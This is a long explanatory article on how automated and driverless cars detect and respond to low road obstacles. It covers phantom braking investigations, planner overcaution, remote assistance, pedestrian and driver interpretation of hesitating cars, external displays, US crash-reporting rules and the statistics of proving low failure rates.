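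The second detector is also faster, taking 7 milliseconds on average to detect obstacles, compared with 69 for the equivalent step in the main software.

A detector that can override the driving software might cause needless braking. To test this, the group put the other vehicle in the next lane, 50 metres ahead, and left the main software working normally. The safety layer added some braking but had little effect on the car's speed, partly because it releases the brakes as soon as a false obstacle disappears from its list. However, the car started that test at 1 m/s, slower than walking pace. At motorway speed, braking and releasing from one update to the next could produce the alternation described above.

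The design corrects only missed objects. If the main software detects a timber but labels it a plastic bag, both lists contain an object in the right place, so the safety layer doesn't intervene. The design probably wouldn't have prevented the Phoenix pole crash either, since Waymo's software had evidently detected the pole.

Bansal and colleagues cite four fatal crashes with public investigation reports to support their focus on missed obstacles. In three of them, driver assistance failed to detect a lorry or a crash barrier. In the fourth, in Tempe, Uber's software kept detecting the woman but changed her label, so comparing two lists might not have triggered the brakes.

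The safety layer can't steer, and it stops intervening once the main software detects the obstacle. In the group's example, a deer jumps in front of the car and the main software misses it at first. The safety layer brakes, then releases the brakes when the main software detects the deer, even if the car then hits it. This is defensible, because hitting the deer might be how the main software avoids a worse collision with another vehicle. It also means the guarantee ends once the two lists agree.

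### Phantom braking as the cost of sensitivity

When real obstacles are rare, a more sensitive detector can add far more phantom braking than real detections. Suppose a car must brake for an obstacle once every 50,000 km and detects 90% of these obstacles. It also brakes for nothing once every 2,000 km, or 25 times over the same distance. A lower threshold raises the detection rate to 95% but doubles the false alarms, so each extra obstacle detected comes with 500 more false alarms. On the penalty scale from the previous section, 500 needless hard stops would carry a penalty of 4,000 points, compared with 100 for hitting the obstacle.

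Such braking has been common enough in driver-assistance systems that US regulators investigated it. NHTSA opened a case on Tesla on 16 February 2022. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2022), the opening summary, lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. The case eventually covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, using Autopilot, FSD or Tesla's cruise control. NHTSA closed it on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything.

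NHTSA's closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes a typical complaint in which the car lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead to explain it. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. NHTSA identified no collisions.

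Simple arithmetic helps explain why. If the driver behind slows by the same amount after a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the gap between the cars shrinks by

lost gap = speed lost × reaction time

If the car in front slows by 10 to 20 mph, the gap behind it shrinks by about 7 to 13 metres. A driver following one second behind at 110 km/h has a gap of 31 metres, which is enough, but someone tailgating at 10 metres could hit the car. If the car in front braked to a stop, the gap would shrink by 46 metres and even the driver one second behind would hit it.

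Complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two software updates in early 2022 that addressed unexpected deceleration, but complaint counts are a poor measure of how well the updates worked. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with media reports, a recall and the opening of the investigation, so publicity probably accounts for part of the rise and fall. The agency also says that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

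NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's data matched the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, but it doesn't say that the switch caused the sudden braking. If the switch did cause it, that would weaken Elon Musk's argument that radar was mostly adding noise.

These episodes also suggest that smoothing has limits. They lasted one to three seconds, which is 10 to 30 frames for a planner that runs ten times a second. If a false detection lasted that long, a three-frame rule would have delayed the braking without preventing it.

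Two investigations of Honda concern automatic emergency braking, which runs in the background while a person drives and is meant to brake hard. In 2024, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of false activations in the CR-V and Accord to an engineering analysis, after counting 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. Accardi's *Key Honda Safety System Under Investigation For Causing Crashes* reports the same step for more than 290,000 Insight and Passport vehicles, and Honda acknowledged 412 reports. The article describes an engineering analysis as the last stage before a possible recall. Neither document gives an outcome.

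A driver can cancel phantom braking by pressing the accelerator, but a passenger in a robotaxi can't. Human drivers have collided with robotaxis that braked unexpectedly.

### Stopping for harmless objects at the roadside

A car can also stop needlessly when its perception is correct, because of an error in its planner. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents PlanFuzz, a method for finding such errors. PlanFuzz generates simulated scenes in which normal driving rules give the car no reason to change its plan, such as scenes where all the obstacles are off the road. It then varies each scene and measures how close the planner comes to abandoning its manoeuvre, which guides the search towards scenes where it does.

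Wan and colleagues tested three planners from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and found nine flaws. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by making it stop permanently. The ninth caused an emergency stop. In simulations, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles that were entirely off the road could make the car stop permanently on an empty street.

The researchers expected overcaution to be common because a single fatal crash can do a company so much damage. Developers have good reason to add a safety margin around every object, but these margins can lead the software to treat a gap as too narrow when the car would easily fit.

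These results are now mainly of historical interest. Both projects have since released newer versions, and the planners in the study used hand-written rules, whereas some newer systems learn to plan from data. PlanFuzz needs access to the planner's code, so outsiders can't use it to check commercial robotaxis for similar flaws.

Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that got stuck for more than ten minutes beside traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. The display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspected that the planner was at fault, although no official report confirmed the cause. The car requested help from remote staff twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside crew eventually had to come.

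### Asking a remote worker

Waiting may do little to help a stopped car identify the object in front of it, because each new frame shows the same object from the same angle. If p stays at 0.15, the planner gets no new input that would change its decision. Companies with an ADS therefore employ remote workers who can look at the car's sensor data and advise it.

Seven companies described their remote assistance arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. The robotaxi company Motional wrote that when its car encounters something ambiguous, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, and sends a remote worker a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The worker approves the plan or suggests another path. The software then checks the surroundings again and moves only if it judges the path safe. If that doesn't resolve the problem, the car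 stays where it is and Motional may send someone to help.

Most of the companies don't let remote workers drive. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that the lorry company's remote workers can't steer, brake or accelerate its lorries. If nobody answers a lorry's request, it is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

Tesla is an exception because its remote workers can take direct control as a last resort, starting from a standstill and driving at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h), according to its letter. This could free a car stuck behind a harmless carton, but it is risky if the obstacle is low and close, because the worker relies on the car's own cameras and can't see an object that the bonnet hides from them. At 10 mph, the car would cross the example camera's 2.7-metre blind zone in 0.6 seconds.

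Remote advice is too slow to prevent a collision at high speed. Waymo says in its letter that an answer takes seconds on average, and that the software resolves most requests itself before a worker replies. At 110 km/h, a car covers 92 metres in three seconds, almost the full distance it needs to stop. Waymo says its remote workers aren't there to help with real-time collision avoidance.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That can be enough if requests are short and spread out. But suppose storm debris stops 500 cars at once, and each needs 30 seconds of a worker's time. The last cars would wait more than three minutes, even if no other cars asked for help.

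It is hard to judge how often unidentified objects lead to such requests. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their workers intervene. Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate the industry's practices, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

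Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. It attributes the drop to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles. These are shares of an undisclosed total, so they don't show how many requests the cars made per mile. However, if the number of obstacle requests had stayed the same, all other requests would have had to increase about 140-fold to produce this change, so a decline in obstacle requests is much more plausible. Motional's cars typically had a person on board to supervise them, so the figures may not apply to an unoccupied robotaxi.

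The companies also say their software can reject unsafe advice. This safeguard is useful when a worker suggests a path through an object the car has detected, but weaker when the car requests help with something it can't determine itself.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the worker wrongly answered no, and the car passed while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Markey's office questions whether the worker had a US driving licence or received outdated information. The office is also concerned about Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, but that doesn't explain this mistake, because the NTSB places the worker in Michigan.

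A worker asked whether an object is a plastic bag could give a wrong answer in the same way, so the planner would do better to treat the answer as evidence than as permission to go. Suppose p is 0.15 and the worker correctly identifies 98% of harmless objects. If the worker wrongly calls 5% of dangerous objects harmless, an answer of "harmless" lowers p to about 0.01, and the car can drive on. If the image is dark or blurred and that error rate is 30%, the same answer lowers p only to 0.05. That is still above the threshold for slowing, so the car should move off slowly or request another look.

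## How other road users misread a hesitating car

People treat a car's movements as messages. They take slowing near a crossing as giving way, creeping into a junction as a claim to go first, and a stop with no obvious cause as an invitation to pass. These movements are implicit signals, which *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians’ crossing decisions* (Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues, 2023) defines as behaviour that changes a road user's own motion and that others can also interpret as a cue to intention. A wave or a flash of the headlights is an explicit signal, because it conveys something without changing the car's motion. According to *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024), drivers combine movements to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests.

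A car that switches back and forth between actions because its danger estimate keeps crossing a threshold makes the same movements as a hesitating human driver, but they don't mean what they usually would. People outside can't tell the difference, and if the car is driverless, they can't check the driver's face.

Other drivers are more likely to misread a hesitating car when the obstacle is low, because few of them can see what the car is reacting to. They can see a red light or a stopped lorry over the car ahead, but that car can hide a low obstacle. Suppose a driver is following a driverless taxi whose bonnet is 0.9 metres high at its front edge. The driver's eyes are 1.2 metres above the road and 27 metres behind that edge. Even looking through the taxi's windows, the driver can see a 15 cm timber only while it is more than about 67 metres ahead of the taxi. At 40 km/h the taxi needs 16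 metres to stop, so its body already hides the timber from the driver behind by the time it has to brake.

### The driver behind

The driver behind sees the taxi's brake lights go on and off in what looks like an empty lane, and naturally assumes that the taxi is lost or looking for a passenger and will soon move again. The driver may stay close, or glance in the mirror for a chance to overtake just as the taxi brakes to a stop. A driver who overtakes and cuts back in immediately after passing the taxi may hit the timber.

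A driver who expects the taxi to keep going probably also reacts later when it brakes. If both vehicles brake equally hard from 40 km/h, the gap between them shrinks by 17 metres when the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, and by 22 metres when the driver takes 2 seconds.

Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University rode on self-driving shuttle buses over a long period and filmed how people reacted to them. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), she says people are often in a hurry, so a machine that suddenly stops in front of them frustrates them even when stopping is technically safest. She adds that human interaction has no "time-out mode", so stopping to show uncertainty can create new problems.

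A stopped car may also back up. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty robotaxi that drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene in June 2026, braked hard while trying to steer away, and then reversed under a remote worker's guidance. Nobody was hurt, but any driver stopped close behind would have had little warning.

### The oncoming driver

A driver coming the other way could see the timber but has little reason to look for it in someone else's lane. The taxi slowing down is more noticeable. If the oncoming driver is waiting to turn across the taxi's path, the slowing looks like a signal to go first.

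Suppose the taxi has slowed to 20 km/h and is 30 metres from the junction. It will arrive in 5.4 seconds, so another driver can safely make a four-second turn across its lane. If the software then reclassifies the timber as a plastic bag and the taxi accelerates at 2 m/s², it arrives in 3.4 seconds, while the other car is still in the taxi's lane. The taxi should detect the turning car and brake again, but that makes its next move even harder for the other driver to predict.

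Barry Brown, who led the research project that Pelikan worked on, saw a similar exchange when he filmed self-driving cars in the United States. At four-way stops, drivers go roughly in order of arrival and use small movements to settle who goes next when the order is unclear. The self-driving cars stopped and took a long time to decide. Stockholm University reports that when they finally moved, another car sometimes moved too, so they stopped again. The other drivers had taken the long wait as an invitation to go, then had to respond to a car creeping forward as if to go first.

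An oncoming driver may also assume that a slow taxi will stay in its lane. But the taxi may swing 2 metres sideways to pass the timber, which takes about 1.4 seconds. In that time, two cars each travelling at 40 km/h get 31 metres closer.

In December 2025, Zoox recalled 332 vehicles that could end up where an oncoming driver wouldn't expect them. That August, a Zoox robotaxi had made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of it. By 5 December, the company had found 62 cases of its cars unnecessarily crossing a lane line at or near an intersection. A car making such a crossing could sometimes also stop in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) reports no collisions.

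The causes Zoox lists are mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route, and badly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. Low objects are not among them. The mislabelled vehicles are the closest parallel to a misjudged timber, because the software acted on a wrong label and the people facing the car could see only what the car did.

### The pedestrian about to cross

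A pedestrian at the kerb who sees the taxi slow down may conclude that it has detected them and is giving way. If the timber is beyond where they want to cross, the taxi will drive through their path before it stops. If the timber is short of that place, the taxi may stop, appear to wait for them, and then steer around the timber as they step out.

In *The Halting problem*, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) examined 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, filmed by enthusiasts riding in self-driving cars. In one video, two adults and two children want to cross a residential street where there is no marked crossing. The car slows, and the adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family starts to walk, the car starts too, and they jump back onto the pavement.

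The family took the car's stop as an invitation and acted on it. University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) quotes Brown as saying that this resembles the main problem in the footage, but gives no count. The videos can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose to study the clips in depth and enthusiasts probably upload awkward moments more readily than dull ones. According to Brown's *The halting problem* (2021), the project used videos of both Tesla's FSD beta, which is driver assistance, and Waymo's driverless cars. The study was not about low obstacles.

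Experiments give better numbers, but on simulated streets. Tian and colleagues put 30 adults in a University of Leeds simulator that projected images on three walls and the floor. A car with no driver approached at 25, 40 or 55 km/h, starting three or six seconds away. It kept a steady speed, braked gently from the start, or held its speed and then braked harder. The participants first crossed whenever they wanted, and later watched clips of the same approaches and judged whether the car was stopping for them.

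Many people mistook a slow car for a yielding one. When the car kept a steady 25 km/h, nearly 90% at first thought it was giving way at six seconds away, and 65% thought so at three seconds. A car passing a doubtful object at that speed could easily give the same impression. But hardly anyone stepped out in front of a steady car three seconds away, so many people who thought it was yielding must still have wanted more evidence before crossing.

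Pedestrians probably don't estimate deceleration directly. Tian and colleagues analyse a visual cue called τ (tau), which is the car's apparent size divided by the rate at which that size is growing. It equals the time the car would take to arrive at its present speed. For a car at distance Z with speed v and deceleration a, τ changes at a rate of

rate of change of τ = aZ/v² − 1

The rate is −1 for a car at a steady speed. Any value above −0.5 means the car is braking hard enough to stop before it reaches the observer. Participants were better at judging the car's intention as the rate rose.

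In both the video example and the Leeds simulator, the car slowed only for a pedestrian. A later Leeds experiment comes closer to the timber case, because the car sometimes slowed for something else. In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people wearing virtual-reality headsets to cross between two approaching cars if they felt comfortable. The second car approached at 30 mph (48 km/h) and began to brake when it was 40 metres away. It stopped for the pedestrian in 80% of the trials. In the rest, it slowed for a queue at a red light further on and drove across the pedestrian's path at about 27 km/h.

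The formula gives a rate at the start of braking of −0.46 when the car was going to stop for the pedestrian and −0.66 when it wasn't, which is a small difference to notice from 40 metres away.

Everyone crossed when the car stopped for them, and people also crossed in 54 to 57% of the trials in which it didn't. In most of those crossings, the pedestrians had set off as soon as the first car passed, when the gap was large enough to cross quickly, so they hadn't misread the second car. The more informative crossings began while the second car was 6 to 39 metres away. Without special lights on the car, these happened in 21% of trials when it was yielding and 11% when it was slowing for the queue. People could therefore tell the difference, but not reliably.

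Lee and colleagues analysed results from 29 people, who had 14 simulated collisions in 522 trials with a car that didn't yield. Five people accounted for all 14 collisions. The researchers excluded a thirtieth participant, whom the car had hit in 17 of 18 such trials.

Neither Leeds experiment involved a low obstacle. In the headset study, participants could see the queue and the red light that explained the braking. Pedestrians who haven't noticed a timber can't see why the car is braking, so they may misread it more often than these results suggest.

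### The rider alongside

A cyclist beside the taxi sees it slow and perhaps drift a little. The cyclist naturally assumes it is pulling over or letting them go ahead, and keeps pedalling into the space next to it. They may not see the timber until the bicycle is nearly level with the taxi's front bumper. If the taxi then steers around the timber at a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², it closes a one-metre gap to the bicycle in about 0.7 seconds, which hardly gives the cyclist time to react.

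The crossing experiments all tested people on foot, so the best evidence for riders comes from crash investigations. In April 2024, two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox test cars four days apart. Both cars were Toyota Highlanders fitted with Zoox's automated driving system, and each had a safety driver. The riders had minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024).

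Zoox described both crashes in its recall chronology. In Las Vegas, its software braked unnecessarily hard for a nearby cyclist while a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind the car and crossed from the left side of its lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, which contributed to the crash.

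Shepardson and Sophia report in Claims Journal that the fault behind the Las Vegas crash could occur when the car's traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. Anyone behind a car at a fresh green light expects it to pull away, so hard braking is especially difficult to anticipate.

NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and closed it in March 2025. It analysed the hard braking that Zoox's software commanded and concluded that the cars had contributed to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users (people without a vehicle body around them, such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists). Three of the four caused injuries. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) links the investigation to recall 25E-019, which covered 258 vehicles.

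Zoox had argued that neither fault was a safety defect, because such situations were rare and the crashes were not severe. It still agreed to the recall, after updating all its cars by 7 November 2024. It said neither problem had recurred since April or ever occurred on its driverless robotaxis.

Cruise recalled the software on all 1,194 of its vehicles for a similar reason in August 2024. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) counts ten crashes to which hard braking by Cruise cars contributed. Four of them injured vulnerable road users. NHTSA examined 7,632 hard-braking events, but it selected them by measures such as the rate of deceleration and didn't judge whether the braking was appropriate. Dividing ten by 7,632 therefore doesn't show how often needless stops contribute to crashes.

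Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) traces the unexpected braking to three faults. The software could wrongly predict what a road user following closely was about to do, lose sensor precision because that road user was so near, or respond wrongly to an unrelated "perceived risk ahead". Such a risk could in principle be a harmless low object, but Cruise doesn't say what the risks were. Low objects were not the reported triggers in either company's recall, but the cases show what can happen behind a car that brakes for a reason nobody else can see.

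In several of these cases the software also misread the rider. A motorcyclist planning to slip past a car expects it to keep its speed, but the car's software may wrongly predict that the motorcycle will hit it. If the car then brakes, a collision becomes more likely. The car may also fail to detect a rider who falls beside it. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, filed after the scooter collision described earlier, this might happen when the car is moving at less than 0.5 m/s and the person is lying immediately next to it.

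### Is the driver behind responsible?

The usual reply, that following drivers must leave enough room to stop whatever the car in front does, is sound. At 40 km/h, a driver two seconds behind the taxi has a gap of 22 metres, which is enough for the emergency stop described above with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. If the timber is real, braking is justified, and a planner that never braked hard in front of a tailgater would sometimes hit things it could have avoided.

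The reply is weaker when the taxi brakes for nothing. A rule that assigns blame doesn't protect the motorcyclist, and developers know that their cars will drive among people who follow too closely. The rule also fits some of the crashes badly, because a rider passing between lanes or pulling out to overtake isn't simply following a car down the middle of a lane. NHTSA evidently didn't consider the rule a complete answer, since it concluded that the cars had contributed to the crashes and obtained recalls from both companies.

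Cruise did not accept NHTSA's conclusion and said that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, but the recall report gives no figures. Even if Cruise was right, comparing how often they brake would not show how dangerous each stop is, because other road users may more easily see why a human driver is braking.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an analysis of Californian automated-car test reports from September 2014 to March 2017. Most of the crashes were rear-end collisions with the automated car in front, usually stopped or nearly stopped. That is what you would expect if drivers behind thought the car was pulling away and it stopped again, but the record would look the same if a distracted driver ran into a car waiting at a red light.

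Rear-end collisions can make up a large share of a car's crashes without happening at a high rate. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes per million miles and are hit from behind in three of them. An automated car that prevented six of the other seven would have four crashes per million miles, three of them rear-end collisions. The rear-end share would rise from 30% to 75% even though the rate had not changed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares shares, which can be calculated without mileage. It can therefore include every company in the federal crash reports, but it doesn't measure rates.

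*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. These results are strong, but they come from liability insurance claims, and when a human driver rear-ends a Waymo, the claim will usually be against that driver. The figures could therefore look just as good if Waymo's braking had contributed to some of those collisions.

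A better test would compare how often automated and human-driven cars are struck from behind per mile on the same streets, and separate out the cases where the front car had just braked unnecessarily. For cases involving low objects, investigators would also need the car's record of what it was braking for.

### Braking earlier and more smoothly

The most promising remedy is for the taxi to brake sooner and more gently, which lets a human driver behind who reacts late compensate by braking harder than the taxi. The table shows the taxi stopping from 40 km/h with its usual half-second delay, while the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and can brake at up to 6 m/s².

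| Taxi's braking | Distance at which it must detect the timber | Timber's height in the example camera's image | Most that the gap behind shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 16 m | 19 pixels | 17 m |
| 4 m/s² | 21 m | 14 pixels | 12 m |
| 2 m/s² | 36 m | 8 pixels | 3 m |

A driver following 10 metres behind would hit the taxi if it braked at 6 or 4 m/s², but not at 2 m/s². To brake that gently, the taxi must detect the timber from more than twice as far away. This is realistic in town but not on a motorway, because braking at 2 m/s² from 110 km/h would require the taxi to detect the timber from about 249 metres, where it is barely one pixel high.

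Early braking helps pedestrians too. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, participants recognised sooner that the simulated car was yielding when it braked from the start, and more of them crossed before it had fully stopped. When it braked late and hard, they tended to wait until it had stopped. For a car approaching at 40 km/h from six seconds away, the early braking was 0.96 m/s² and the late braking 2.34 m/s². *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) also concludes that early deceleration can show an intention to give way, and adds that the car may then be able to accelerate again without fully stopping, which would keep traffic moving.

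Early braking for a low obstacle, however, can mislead pedestrians. The taxi has to start slowing while the evidence is still poor, so it will slow more often for shadows and bags, and each time a pedestrian may think it is yielding. If the software then dismisses the object and the taxi speeds up, a pedestrian is more likely to be in the road already because the early braking looked like a clear signal to cross.

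The planner can reduce this risk by accounting for the pedestrian's likely response. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) presents such a planner, which combines predicting the pedestrian's behavior with choosing the car's motion. It is meant to let automated cars control what their movements communicate.

The penalties used earlier show how such a planner might change its choice. When the chance p that an object is dangerous is 0.10, the expected penalty is 10 for driving on, 5 for slowing and 8 for hard braking, so the car slows. Now suppose someone is waiting at the kerb, and slowing and then speeding up carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting them. If the penalty for hitting a person is 10,000, this risk raises the expected penalty for slowing by 10, to 15. Hard braking now has the lowest expected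 penalty, so the car should stop and let the person cross before it deals with the object. If it detects the pedestrian early enough, it can stop gently.

Pelikan also recommends that cars recognise when people are making room and accelerate promptly. In the video of the family, the adults waved the car on before it stopped. If the software had recognised the wave and the road was clear, driving on would have been less confusing than stopping for 11 seconds.

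### Hazard lights and external displays

Hazard lights would at least give the driver behind a reason to be careful. NHTSA's investigation of Cruise also covered cars that had become stuck in the road. NHTSA noted that these cars turned on their hazard lights automatically, which made the cars easier to detect, and none of the incidents it reviewed led to a crash or injury. This is modest evidence in favour of hazard lights on a stationary car, but it doesn't show that they would prevent a collision with a car that is still slowing, when the driver behind has only a second or two to notice them and work out what they mean.

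Hazard lights also don't show what other people most need to know, which is whether the taxi will stop, move off or steer around something. On most cars they use the same lamps as the indicators, so a cyclist alongside could lose the one signal that would have warned of a swerve. A reasonable compromise is to switch them on once the taxi has committed to stopping, then switch them off and indicate before it moves around the timber.

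External displays, which researchers call external human–machine interfaces (eHMIs), could be more specific. Designs include text, symbols and bands of light. The evidence that they change what pedestrians do is mixed. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), participants rated a car's speed, distance and yielding behaviour as more important than any explicit cue, and changing the car's exterior made little difference to how many of them crossed in front of it.

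A signal that people already understand can have a larger effect, which can be dangerous. Lee and colleagues tested a slowly pulsing cyan light band and flashing headlights, which British drivers commonly use to mean "after you". Both came on whenever the car began to brake, even when it was braking for the queue. Of the 14 collisions, 11 happened with the flashing headlights. Participants became more cautious as the trials went on, and 13 of the collisions happened in the first two of the three blocks. But a person meeting a driverless taxi for the first time has had no such practice. Lee and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which about 30% of participants collided with a car whose display falsely indicated that it was yielding.

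The speed of a display's animation can also affect how people respond to a slowing car. *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI*, published in February 2026, varied the speed, pattern and size of animated light bands. The car slowed down in every trial, but participants declined to cross in 93 of 640 trials when the animation was fast and in 44 of 640 when it was slow. The study did not test how people respond to a car slowing for a low obstacle.

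A display for the timber case has a more basic problem, because its messages can be no more reliable than the software behind it. If the danger estimate keeps crossing a threshold and the display changes each time, people will see contradictory messages instead of contradictory movements. Showing "yielding" whenever the taxi slows would repeat the mistake that caused the collisions in the headset study. The 2024 review cites a recommendation to use displays only when it is safe to cross, since people may misinterpret a message that the car is not yielding.

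A plain sign on the back of the taxi, such as "object ahead", might be more useful. It would alert the driver behind to an object that the taxi blocks from view, and nobody would take it as an invitation to cross. The sign would be wrong whenever the object was a shadow, but a driver who believed it would mostly just leave more room. The experiments described here didn't test such a sign, and people would have to understand it at a glance, in sunlight, and even if they can't read English.

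## How the risk is measured and tested

For low obstacles, the most useful safety figure would be a failure rate:

failure rate = encounters that the car handled wrongly / all encounters

US public records contain some of the encounters with unusual low obstacles that ended in a crash and almost none of those that went well. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often these encounters end in a crash for a commercial robotaxi or driver-assistance system.

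### What US crash reports capture

The Standing General Order requires named companies to report certain crashes, which NHTSA calls a primary source of information about possible defects. The version in force since June 2025 defines a crash as an impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car also counts as involved if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's collision. The automation must have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so switching off just before impact doesn't exempt a crash from reporting.

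The duty to report depends on who was driving:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Other damage above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
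| Damage of $1,000 or less, if the car struck something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly report | No report |

A robotaxi that cracks its bumper on a timber should therefore appear in the data, however cheap the repair, but a much worse impact under driver assistance may be missing. The Tesla that hit a metal ramp on its coast-to-coast trip in September 2025 needed repairs estimated at more than $22,000. Because nobody was hurt, Tesla had no duty to report the crash unless an airbag went off.

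There is no crash to report if either kind of car rolls over a hose without damage, fails to detect a ladder in the next lane, or straddles an undetected timber. A hedgehog isn't property or a road user as the order defines the term, so killing one probably doesn't count unless it damages the car. Phantom braking enters the data only if it leads to a crash.

The reports are also uneven. NHTSA warns that many driver-assistance systems record little about a crash, and that the manufacturer may never learn of it unless the owner contacts them. A company can therefore look worse than others because its cars send back more detailed data. Companies must report new information they receive, but they don't have to look for it.

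Companies may ask to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its permitted operating conditions, and the narrative. The public files still show what the car hit, but an analyst usually needs the narrative to tell whether an "object" was a sofa or a slack chain, and needs the version to tell whether an update fixed the problem.

The biggest gap in the crash data is that NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, let alone how many low objects they meet. Without that last figure, a collision count can't show how often cars hit the low objects they meet. Waymo's 2025 recall covered 16 collisions with chains and gates over two years. If its cars met 1,600 chains and gates in that time, they hit 1% of them, but if they met 160,000, they hit only 0.01%. The count also excludes any chain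 that the software missed but the car happened not to reach.

### How many encounters a low failure rate requires

Suppose a company did record every encounter, and its cars handled all of them correctly. That doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each encounter has the same probability of failure, p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is

chance of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

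The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a car fails in no more than 1% of encounters with low obstacles, a company needs about 300 encounters without a failure. If a car meets a low obstacle in its path once every 100,000 miles, that takes about 30 million miles. The 300 comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the maximum failure rate. The 3 is used because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

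Any failures along the way increase the distance:

| Failures observed | 95% upper bound | Encounters needed to stay below 1% | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 63 million |

One test car covering 150 miles a day would need almost 550 years to drive 30 million miles, while a fleet of 3,000 such cars would need 67 days. A large robotaxi company can therefore gather this evidence in normal service, but a newcomer can't gather it before launch. The 1% target isn't especially strict either, since at that rate the same fleet would mishandle a low obstacle about once every three weeks.

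The calculation also favours the company. It treats all low obstacles as one group, although a car that handles 300 strips of tyre correctly may still miss most chains. To establish a separate 1% limit for chains, the company would need to test 300 chains, which are presumably much rarer than tyres. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. After an update that changes the detector, the earlier miles are good evidence about the new version only if the company can show that the change didn't affect how the car handles low objects.

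### Staged tests and simulation

The quickest way to get 300 encounters is to stage them on a closed track. If each run toward a timber takes five minutes, 300 runs take 25 hours. Because the test team knows exactly where the timber was, it can also count detection failures that did no harm, which crash reports omit.

The results of those runs apply only to that timber on that track. Three hundred passes on one dry afternoon are closer to one encounter repeated 300 times than to 300 independent encounters. Safety also limits which test objects the team can use. A foam block painted to look like concrete won't wreck the car, but it reflects radar differently from concrete. A dummy on the ground may not reflect laser light as skin and clothing do.

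A team can make better use of its runs by testing each set of conditions separately and weighting the results by how common those conditions are:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of encounters in a condition × failure rate in that condition)

Take some made-up figures:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Failure rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
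| Dry night | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Wet night | 5% | 20% | 1.00% |

The total is 1.32%, and three quarters of it comes from wet nights. Only about 15 of 300 ordinary encounters would happen on a wet night, so a company that relied on ordinary encounters would learn little about its worst condition. A test team can stage 300 wet-night runs instead. It still needs road data to estimate what share of encounters happens in each condition, and it can't include a condition in the total if it hasn't thought of it.

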